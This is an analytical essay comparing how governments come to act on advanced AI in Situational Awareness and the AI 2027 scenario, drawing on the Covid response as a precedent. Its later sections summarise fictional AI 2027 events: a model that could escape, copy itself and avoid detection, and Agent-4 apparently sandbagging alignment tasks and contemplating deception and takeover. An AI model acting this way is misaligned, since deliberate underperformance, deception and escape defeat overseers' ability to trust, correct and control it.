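# How governments wake up to advanced AI without a disaster in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

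## What are the two scenarios, and what counts as a government waking up without a disaster?

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are two forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop over the rest of this decade. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both describe the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. They then describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI does most AI research and progress becomes rapid, followed by superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task.

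In both Situational Awareness and AI 2027, governments begin by paying little attention to advanced AI and end up directing it, before AI has caused any mass deaths. They change course because of a visible jump in what AI can do, a discovery about a foreign rival, or an internal company document that reaches the press. Both forecasts make it seem much more obvious than it is that real governments would behave this way.

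### Aschenbrenner's essays

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intent. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked sensitive safety documents, according to *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of lecture slides from Rose-Hulman. Two months later he posted *Situational Awareness*, which has five chapters and runs to 165 pages. Aschenbrenner (2024) says it draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

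Situational Awareness forecasts technical progress by extending trend lines. It estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add about as much again, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. It also counts gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work alone, and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". It has no comparable trend line for politics, where it argues from history, mainly from the atomic bomb and Covid.

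The chapter on government in *Situational Awareness*, *The Project*, is named after the US government-led AGI effort that Aschenbrenner expects by 2027 or 2028. He insists that his main claim, that this effort will come whether people like it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive." But much of the chapter argues that startups cannot guard or control superintelligence and that a government project is the only sane option. His prediction relies on these arguments too, because he expects officials to step in mainly on the grounds that doing so looks obviously right to anyone who understands the technology. The prediction therefore holds only if officials come to see AI roughly as he does.

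Aschenbrenner calls the whole series the single most likely course of the decade, with very large error bars, and says he almost certainly got important parts wrong. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* warned readers in 2024 that he was an AI investor and "not a disinterested party". His investment firm, also named Situational Awareness, dates its founding to September 2024. Its fund lost most of its value in July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. By November he was looking at ways to rebuild it, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). The fund's loss is poor evidence either way about what governments will do.

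### The AI 2027 scenario

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story with dated events. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and left in 2024. In a 2021 scenario, written more than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted sweeping chip export controls and $100 million training runs. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable.

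*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Its main measure of capability is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's algorithmic research goes with AI than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes a week and a half's algorithmic progress in one week. The multiplier leaves out gains from larger computers, which account for about half of current progress in the scenario's estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the US government wakes up in early 2027, possibly because of AI's potential in cyberwarfare, and draws the companies into something like a defence contractor's relationship with the state.

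AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy. The story was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again. A more hopeful branch was added later from roughly the same premises, so the published version has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. AI 2027 recommends neither.

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In these exercises, 8 to 14 people spend about four hours acting out the development of AGI, which is the nearest thing in either forecast to a test of how governments might respond. The games start in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has already stolen it. The AI Futures Project chose that date as the last point that feels anything like a robust prediction, and it thinks major government intervention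 is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. The games can therefore only suggest what happens after that point, not whether governments might wake up earlier. Their results vary, and in some of them the governments stay "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. Past players include AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists, who are not very good stand-ins for a president and a national security council.

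AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) gives the scenario's guess about which goals the AIs end up with odds of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, since anything that specific is unlikely. A story that combines dozens of such guesses will certainly be wrong somewhere, so its political developments are better judged one at a time.

### What the dates mean

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the single year its authors thought most likely for AGI. Their median, the date by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, was different. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, 2029 10 per cent and 2030 5 per cent, and spreads the remaining half over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by the time of publication, and his colleagues' medians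 lay in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile of speed.

Newspapers often missed this. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted a new forecast of autonomous coding in the early 2030s with an old one of 2027. Yet the same article quoted an X post in which Kokotajlo said the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published and had since become a bit longer. His group then corrected several press reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

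The forecasts then shifted back towards earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

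The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 per cent in even their model's most aggressive forecast. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

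*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the last step, to superintelligence. It points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI researchers, human or artificial, cannot produce quickly. This is a fair objection to the forecast of superintelligence, but not to the earlier milestone of automated AI research, which might be enough on its own to alarm a government.

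Since August, the group has based its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. The dates therefore indicate how much time governments have if no one slows development, not how likely the group thinks it is that governments will step in.

### Four steps of waking up

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both write about governments waking up, but neither defines the phrase. It could describe a senator who attends a briefing or a president who seizes a data centre. The four-step scale below, which comes from neither source, is used to compare the two scenarios with each other and with what governments actually do.

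1. The government notices. Officials with the power to act learn what the newest systems can do and where they seem to be heading.
2. It believes. Those officials treat advanced AI as a matter of the first rank and change their other plans to fit.
3. It mobilises resources. Money, staff, chips, electricity and legal powers go to the problem on a scale that matches the belief.
4. It takes control. The state decides who may build and run the most capable systems, whether through ownership, contracts, licences or an order to stop.

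A government wakes up fully when it goes from ignoring advanced AI to acting on it as a top priority, but it can stall along the way. In Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb, the US government noticed the issue well before it mobilised. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939 and an advisory committee followed, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not start until December 1941. International relations scholars use the term "securitisation" for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional measures. Securitisation is one way a government can move from noticing AI to taking control of its development. A government that takes control is not necessarily being cautious, since it may want to speed development up.

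### What might set it off

Six kinds of trigger recur in arguments about AI and government, and they work in different ways:

- A capability jump is a point at which AI can visibly do something important that it could not do before. Nobody need have come to harm.
- A frightening demonstration makes a danger vivid. Aschenbrenner's examples are AI that helps novices make bioweapons and AI that hacks critical systems on its own.
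- An intelligence finding tells officials something hidden about a rival, for instance that Chinese spies have got inside an American AI company.
- A leaked document tells the public what insiders already knew. In *AI 2027* a leak in October 2027 leads to an Oversight Committee, a joint body of company and government.
- A contained incident is a real event, such as a break-in by an AI system, that stops short of large-scale harm.
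- A catastrophe brings mass deaths or damage on a national scale.

The categories overlap somewhat. A "warning shot" commonly means an alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that shows what a worse one could look like. It can be a demonstration or a contained incident. Political scientists use "focusing event" for any sudden, widely seen event that pushes an issue onto the government's agenda. A catastrophe would almost certainly qualify, but a secret intelligence finding would not, because the public never sees it. Waking up without a disaster means the government takes these steps before any AI catastrophe has happened.

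It is hard to decide whether the theft of an AI model counts as a disaster. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Early in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model speeds up the company's algorithmic research by 50 per cent, and *AI 2027* estimates that China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole the weights. Such a theft would seriously harm the United States, but nobody would die, nothing would be destroyed, and OpenBrain would still have its copy.

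The discovery of a theft is classed here as an intelligence finding, not a catastrophe. A theft moves a government only if it is discovered, and mainly because it reveals that the rival badly wants the technology and that the company cannot protect it. If the thief later used the stolen model to bring down a power grid and thousands died, that would be a catastrophe. One could argue that the theft itself should count as one too. Aschenbrenner predicts that leaks of AGI secrets to China will be the national security establishment's greatest regret of the decade, and officials who felt that way would hardly describe themselves as acting before a disaster. Anyone who counts a great strategic loss as a disaster will find fewer disaster-free awakenings in *AI 2027*, where China steals the leading American model.

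### Why the trigger matters

Many plans for handling advanced AI include drastic government action. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out seven safety features for a future in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. The AI Futures Project has moved from prediction to advice. It published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Companies might conceivably manage a pause alone, but a treaty requires governments.

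If only a catastrophe can make governments wake up to advanced AI, every plan that relies on their waking up also relies on a disaster. The disaster would have to happen, come before AI is beyond anyone's control, be recognised as caused by AI, and be bad enough to make a legislature act but mild enough to leave a working state. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how needing several conditions at once lowers the odds. No decent planner can try to improve those odds by making a disaster more likely.

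If milder triggers are enough to make governments act, the prospects are better, and people can usefully prepare by testing models, showing officials the results, and drafting laws in advance. Some have doubted this since the essays were published. Leicht, in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, thought it implausible that government would respond decisively at the relevant time. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of Aschenbrenner's political prescriptions remained unfulfilled or had gone into reverse by May 2026, though some of the deadlines run to 2028 or beyond.

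## How does Washington come to act in Situational Awareness?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will act because people inside it gradually come to believe that superintelligence is close. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he models this on 2023, when AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. He thinks that after a couple more years like that, policies that now sound absurd will be open for discussion.

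### The path to The Project

Situational Awareness predicts the next shocking jumps in AI by 2025 or 2026. AI will beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue. Some companies will be worth $10 trillion, and investors will go into a mania. If that isn't enough, by 2027 or 2028 models will be trained on computing clusters that cost over $100 billion, and AI agents will start to automate software engineering and other office jobs. Scientists, executives and officials will slowly come to agree that AGI is near.

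In Situational Awareness, the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI come at some point, in bioweapons, hacking or something else. By then China has probably started a formidable AGI effort, and Americans may discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading US labs. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington becomes sombre, and people in the Pentagon and in congressional briefings ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Project starts between late 2026 and 2028. The intelligence explosion follows in 2028 or 2029, so on this timetable the government is in charge before the most dangerous period begins.

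Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act mainly because of the growing consensus, which he thinks will form eventually whatever else happens. He does not think it will take a war. He is sure that there will be frightening demonstrations, but not what they will be. He calls the discovery of Chinese infiltration inevitable but is less certain of its effect. In one passage he writes that it will "perhaps" cause a stir, and in a later one that it is fairly likely to be a major factor in the final trigger. He also writes that security alone is enough to make a government project necessary, but he is giving a reason to have one rather than predicting what will bring it about.

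Situational Awareness then adds, in passing, that a lot depends on "key warning shots", but does not say what these might be. They could include real damage done by an AI system. If officials do nothing after each jump in capability and act only after such damage, the jumps were not enough to make them act.

Revenue looks like the weakest of Aschenbrenner's triggers. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released with the essays, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that lots of businesses have $100 billion in revenue and nobody stays up all night talking about them. Aschenbrenner answered that the important moment is when Washington and Beijing realise that superintelligence will be decisive for national power. His answer more or less concedes the point, since revenue might get officials to look at AI without persuading them that it is a weapon.

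*Situational Awareness* also likens the coming AI boom to the stock market crash of early 2020, which made many people take Covid seriously. But a crash makes a president look for its cause, while a president who sees share prices soar mostly wants them to stay high.

### What he expects the government to set up

Aschenbrenner thinks outright nationalisation is possible but expects "a more suave orchestration". In his scenario, the leading labs merge "voluntarily", in the same sense that AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, which would work with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. A few hundred core researchers move to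 a secure site, where they accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

Democratic allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, would join, and private companies would develop civilian uses once the worst danger had passed. Aschenbrenner notes that this would be an unusually private way to handle a weapon of mass destruction. Companies that make parts for American nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one.

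A project like that would reach the last of the four steps, at which the state takes control. Aschenbrenner's prediction is much less specific in his interview with Patel, where he says state involvement could range from nationalisation to a contractor relationship, and that at the very least intelligence agencies will have to run security for the labs. A government could provide that security and still let the companies decide what to build and whom to sell it to.

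The prediction is so loose that it is hard to see what would prove it wrong. By May 2026, according to Dubach, the labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions, but Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and its model Claude had become the first authorised for classified networks. This could be called the beginning of The Project, although it would take 5,000 contracts of that size to reach a trillion dollars. The prediction is worth testing in its strict form, which requires a merger, trillions in public money and a secure site, because only that form puts the state in charge.

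### Why he thinks it inevitable

Aschenbrenner never lays his argument out in steps, but it comes down to three premises:

1. Superintelligence will decide military power.
2. Officials will see this before superintelligence exists.
3. Once they see it, they will not leave the technology to a startup.

If all three are true, the US government takes charge before anyone has built superintelligence.

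Aschenbrenner bases the military premise on the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the Western coalition had a technological lead of 20 or 30 years and a kill ratio of 100 to 1. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, in which case a two-year lead would equal 20 years or more at the normal pace. He imagines sensors finding hidden nuclear submarines and swarms of tiny drones destroying them. Factories might not be able to produce new weapons as fast as AI invented them, but most people who accept that superintelligence is coming will probably accept something like his premise.

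The claim about startups is plausible if superintelligence is like an atomic bomb, which nobody would have let a startup improvise. It is less plausible if superintelligence is like electricity or steel. No modern army can fight without those, yet Washington leaves their production mostly to private firms and keeps secret only the designs of particular weapons. The claim therefore depends largely on whether AI is already a weapon when a lab finishes training it, or an ingredient that someone still has to build into one. Aschenbrenner answers, reasonably, that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. Electricity companies never gave officials that reason to step in, but officials will act on it only if they believe it.

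The argument depends most on the remaining claim, that officials will see superintelligence coming, and this claim has the least support. Aschenbrenner reports that he spent a year bringing up The Project with friends in San Francisco. Most had never considered the idea, and most found it obvious once they had. People in his circle were unusually likely to expect superintelligence already, so their agreement is evidence about what people conclude once they hold that belief. It is little evidence about whether a deputy secretary of defense will come to share it.

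Situational Awareness also offers a thought experiment in which a lab develops superintelligence tomorrow, and claims that the federal government would of course step in. It probably would, but the argument depends on foresight, and this example requires none because the superintelligence already exists.

Aschenbrenner otherwise relies on historical analogies to the atomic bomb and Covid. When Patel asked him whether the national security apparatus would realise what was coming, he called it "a really key question" and answered that there would be a few more years like 2023 and some of the same dynamic as in Covid. Patel also questioned the politics, since a crash programme would raise energy bills and automate people's jobs, and there would be no Nazis to beat. Aschenbrenner replied that much depends on how far people see and feel what is happening. That answer is sensible, but it makes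 The Project depend on the awakening that he calls inevitable.

### Does Covid show a government acting on a forecast?

Covid is an important precedent for Aschenbrenner, who opens the series with it, as Fortune (2025) noted, and returns to it in the chapter on government. By his account, almost nobody took the virus seriously in late February 2020. The mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and all Aschenbrenner could do was buy masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks the entire country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects officials to ignore AI's progress until its effects are close, then react on a similarly enormous scale.

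The government had early warnings. According to Just Security's (2020) timeline, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) heard about the virus from Chinese colleagues on 3 January, and the news soon reached the National Security Council. (A report that US military intelligence had warned of the outbreak in November 2019 is doubtful, and the Pentagon denied it.) On 28 January, when the country had five confirmed cases, the national security adviser told President Trump that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency, according to the journalist Bob Woodward.

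Three days later the administration declared a public health emergency, and soon afterwards it barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. No American was yet known to have died. This part of the story supports Aschenbrenner most, because the government was acting on what it expected. But these measures required very little of Americans at home.

The expensive measures took longer. On 23 February Peter Navarro, the president's economic adviser, warned in a memo that Covid might kill one to two million Americans, and asked for at least $3 billion. Two days later Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told reporters that wider spread in the United States was "not so much a question of if, but when", according to PBS's *Virus spread in U.S. is not a question of 'if but when'* (2020). Trump complained that she was scaring the stock markets and threatened to fire her. The first reported American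 death was on 29 February, according to the CDC's chronology. Trump announced social distancing guidelines on 16 March, 22 days after Navarro's memo.

That same day, Imperial College London published a forecast that 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody acted to stop the virus. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) credited the forecast with quickly changing policy in both countries, so this looks like a clear case of a model changing what governments do.

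However, similar estimates already existed. The number was close to the top of Navarro's range, and *Trump and the Coronavirus Death Projections* (2020) describes CDC scenarios, reported on 13 March, that ran from 200,000 to 1.7 million deaths. The difference was that people could now see more harm. Italy had locked down, and the virus had spread from 15 confirmed US cases in mid-February to all 50 states by 17 March. Even after the forecast, Trump still wanted on 24 March to open the country by Easter. He did not extend the guidelines until 29 March, when he cited the 2.2 million figure as though it were new.

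Relief spending tracked the damage even more closely. CBO, Congress's budget office, estimated that the relief law of 6 March would add $8 billion to deficits, the law of 18 March $192 billion, and the main relief act, the CARES Act of 27 March, $1.721 trillion. When the Senate passed the CARES Act on 25 March, the country had roughly the toll reported in KFF Health News' *United States Death Toll Climbs Past 1,000*, more than 65,000 cases and 900 deaths. The House passed the act and Trump signed it two days later, and by that evening there were over 100,000 cases and 1,500 deaths, according to Associated Press' *US coronavirus cases top 100,000, most in world* (2020). KPAX's *Coronavirus updates* reported that a record 3.3 million people had filed for unemployment in a single week.

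By March 2020, Covid was already a national catastrophe, and much of the multi-trillion-dollar CARES Act compensated for losses that were already happening, some of them caused by the shutdowns themselves. The act sent out cheques of $1,200, raised unemployment benefits and lent money to businesses. The trillions that Aschenbrenner expects for chips and power stations would instead be invested in advance.

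A good objection is that the response was far bigger than the deaths so far could explain. About 1,500 Americans had died when Trump signed the act, which is 4 per cent of the 37,000 he said on 24 March that flu kills in an average year. No Congress would spend $1.7 trillion on that few deaths. Legislators were plainly thinking about how many more people would die, and they were right to. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 Case Surveillance* (Stokes, Zambrano and colleagues, 2020) gives a total of 103,700 American deaths by 30 May, about 70 times as many as at the signing.

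Covid shows that governments can act on an extrapolation, but it isn't an example of a government taking costly action before anyone had died. In March 2020 people could watch the harm multiply. Deaths in Europe rose from 31 on 1 March to 30,089 at the end of the month, according to *Pandemic March*, and officials could look back to the 1918 flu pandemic for an idea of how bad it might get. A chart of AI capabilities measures what the systems can do rather than harm, so an official could accept every point on it and still doubt that it leads to anything terrible. The closest AI equivalent of March 2020 would be a run of small but real incidents, each worse than the last. That is nearer to the warning shots that Aschenbrenner mentions in passing than to the capability jumps at the centre of his story.

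### "Not if but when"

Aschenbrenner writes that the question is "not if but when" the government will wake up to advanced AI. It might understand what is happening a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, which would leave time to secure the labs, prepare officials and get a merged organisation working. Or it might understand only in the middle of the explosion, after China had stolen the secrets and the weights. He predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and he told Patel that he expected it to be like Covid, "where it's kind of too late."

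Aschenbrenner presents this as a worry about how well The Project will go, but it is also a reason to doubt the prediction that The Project will happen in time to matter. In 2020, 48 days passed between the national security adviser's warning and the distancing guidelines. Aschenbrenner thinks an intelligence explosion could fit a decade of AI research into a year. At that speed, 48 days would cover about 16 months of progress at the ordinary pace. A government that started late and moved that slowly might take control only after superintelligence existed, and then the premise that officials will see it beforehand would be false.

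The best-known criticism of the dates in *Situational Awareness* argued instead that AGI by 2027 was much too early. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the national security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) wrote that language models could not reason, that good public training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop the models making things up. The best model scored 43 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that work like their own would be automated by 2060.

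Most of this evidence is now out of date. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, only weeks after the article appeared. By May 2026, according to Dubach, a Google model was scoring 94.3 per cent on a graduate-level science test. The survey's date of 2060 looks far too late compared with the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. Aschenbrenner's technical dates have so far been much more accurate than his political ones.

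Kannegieter's political worry has held up better. He fears that leaders who think they are in an existential race with only a few years left could justify almost anything, and he points to the domino theory, the fear that one country after another would fall to communism, which helped take the United States into Vietnam. He means this as a warning against Aschenbrenner's rhetoric, but it is also better evidence than Covid for the premise Aschenbrenner most needs. In Vietnam, Washington accepted enormous losses because of a forecast about a rival, well before most of the countries in the forecast could have fallen, and most of them never did. If officials act most readily on forecasts about an enemy they already fear, then the discovery of Chinese spies in an American lab is more likely to trigger action than another jump in what the models can do.

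## How do Washington and Beijing come to act in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* puts nearly every kind of trigger into one story. Between February and October 2027, its fictional US government sees a jump in what AI can do, discovers a Chinese theft, learns that a model could help amateurs design bioweapons, and finds a leaked company memo in the newspaper. China acts before any of these events. The order of the events and the US response to each show which triggers the AI Futures Project thinks would make a government act, and how far it would go.

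| Date | Trigger | Who knows | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Party hawks warn that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI | Chinese leaders | China starts to nationalise AI research |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows officials its new model, Agent-2 | The silo and Chinese spies | The White House moves AI from fifth to second priority but defers nationalisation |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | OpenBrain's leaders and the White House | Washington adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent |
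| May 2027 | The President sees an early Agent-3 | The President and his advisers | Washington tightens security |
| August 2027 | AI is plainly doing most AI research | The officials in the silo | The White House concentrates on the race and draws up emergency plans |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 | Everyone | The government sets up the Oversight Committee |
| November 2027, slowdown ending only | DeepCent is catching up | The President and the AI companies | The President closes rival AGI projects and sells their computing power to OpenBrain |

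### Beijing moves first

In mid-2026, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather China made physical things. But hawks in the Communist Party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race, and he commits fully to an AI push he had tried to avoid. Chinese companies must start sharing information immediately. Over the following year, their best researchers merge into a group led by DeepCent, and over 80 per cent of new AI chips go to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

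China therefore goes from believing in AI to taking control of it in more or less a single decision. In the story, no accident, leak or secret report prompts the decision. This is the clearest case in either forecast of a government waking up without a disaster, and also the least explained. The General Secretary changes his mind within a few sentences, and the reader never learns what the hawks told him that he had not heard before. The date is also a bit uncertain, since Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten has China waking up in early 2027, around the same time as the United States and about half a year later than in the scenario he helped to write.

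The AI Futures Project considers its forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because that part extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the scenario, China wakes up to advanced AI during that period, but no one can predict from those trends what a General Secretary will do.

China's early start helps prompt Washington to act, although China still has too few chips to take the lead. Once committed to the race, China steps up its plans to steal OpenBrain's weights, and the theft later brings American military staff into the company.

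### Fifty officials in the silo

Washington starts small in late 2026, when the Defense Department begins to contract directly with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, though the department's bureaucracy slows the work. The contract is public, but OpenBrain doesn't draw attention to it. It becomes important later, when the government uses it to get into the company.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic research. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it. The decision looks responsible, and it also suits OpenBrain, which would rather use the model for its own research.

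Only the silo knows everything Agent-2 can do. A note in *AI 2027* breaks down its 250 members:

| OpenBrain staff (200) | Government officials (50) |
|---|---|
| 140 who work on making the models more capable | 15 from the White House |
| 25 in security, monitoring and control | 10 from the Defense Department |
| 15 who prepare for dangerous capabilities | 10 from the Energy Department |
| 10 executives | 10 from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency |
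| 10 in alignment, who try to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend | 5 from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models |

Several Chinese spies are in the project too, some of them coerced through relatives at home.

The list includes nobody from Congress. According to another note, Congress and the courts cannot stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. So when *AI 2027* describes the US government waking up, it mostly means the president and a few dozen other people.

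American officials learn about AI from the company that makes it. In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, because the executive branch is more or less the only body that could stop it and might be displeased to find out some other way. The motive is plausible, but the first American step then depends on a company choosing to be fairly open. Officials also hear mostly from people with a reason to continue, since OpenBrain's capabilities researchers outnumber its alignment researchers in the silo by 14 to 1.

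Officials are most interested in AI's hacking ability. A single copy of Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and they find weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, where first place always goes to the current crisis. Somebody suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and a staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. His advisers on this are technology industry leaders, who tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He only adds more security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department.

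In AI 2027, a jump in capability is enough to convince a government that advanced AI matters, even though nobody has been hurt and hardly anyone outside the silo knows the model exists. But the government does very little in response at first.

China then steals Agent-2's weights, and the White House learns of it from OpenBrain. It responds more strongly than before. Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already cut much of its computing power off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

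Kannegieter's example of Vietnam suggested that officials act most readily when they fear an enemy, and this part of the story fits well. The President adds requirements to a contract after a demonstration of Agent-2, but attacks a foreign company after the model's theft. Everything he does after the theft is about China, however. His government guards OpenBrain more closely without questioning what the company is building.

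### From the briefing in May to the plans of August

In May the President and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what that means. Most politicians and government employees still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because they have no access to the newest models and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction.

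The government responds mainly by tightening security. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and people who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. America's allies know even less than Congress. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only outside release as deployment, so British officials don't hear about the models OpenBrain keeps for itself.

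In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. An outside evaluator retrains the model on public data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions for designing them. The government believes that terrorists who got hold of the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

This is almost exactly the kind of terrifying demonstration that Aschenbrenner expects to help wake Washington. AI 2027 mentions no government action in response. The model resists misuse as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers, and the story moves on to its effects on office work and video games. OpenBrain's competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

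In August the White House finally grasps the intelligence explosion because of its speed. When AI made research only two or three times faster, officials could think of it as the equivalent of good personal assistants, but now AIs are obviously doing most of the research themselves. The mood among officials in the silo is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. They wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. The President also rightly asks whether the AIs are on America's side, but he gets his answer from OpenBrain, which assures him that its systems are fully obedient.

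Most of the White House's next steps are meant to win the race against China. It tightens export controls on chips and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It gives its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, limited access to Agent-3. It also prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry, to take data centres from other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for DeepCent. The Pentagon plans physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

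A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that escapes human control. Even in this scenario, the intelligence agencies mainly worry that the AI would ally with a foreign adversary. Nobody is sure how to prevent that, so the government and the company agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Diplomats outline an arms control treaty, but the administration would rather increase its lead, and Chinese overtures produce no agreement.

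By August the White House has clearly woken up to AI. It treats AI as a top priority, spends political capital on it and has a plan to seize private property. But it is mostly focused on a race with China, and a government with that focus could easily make the risk from AI itself worse.

### What the leak adds

In September OpenBrain creates Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. Its safety team soon suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Copies of the model do better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Monitoring of its internal activity also suggests that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. The researchers write an internal memo asking OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. The company's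 leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

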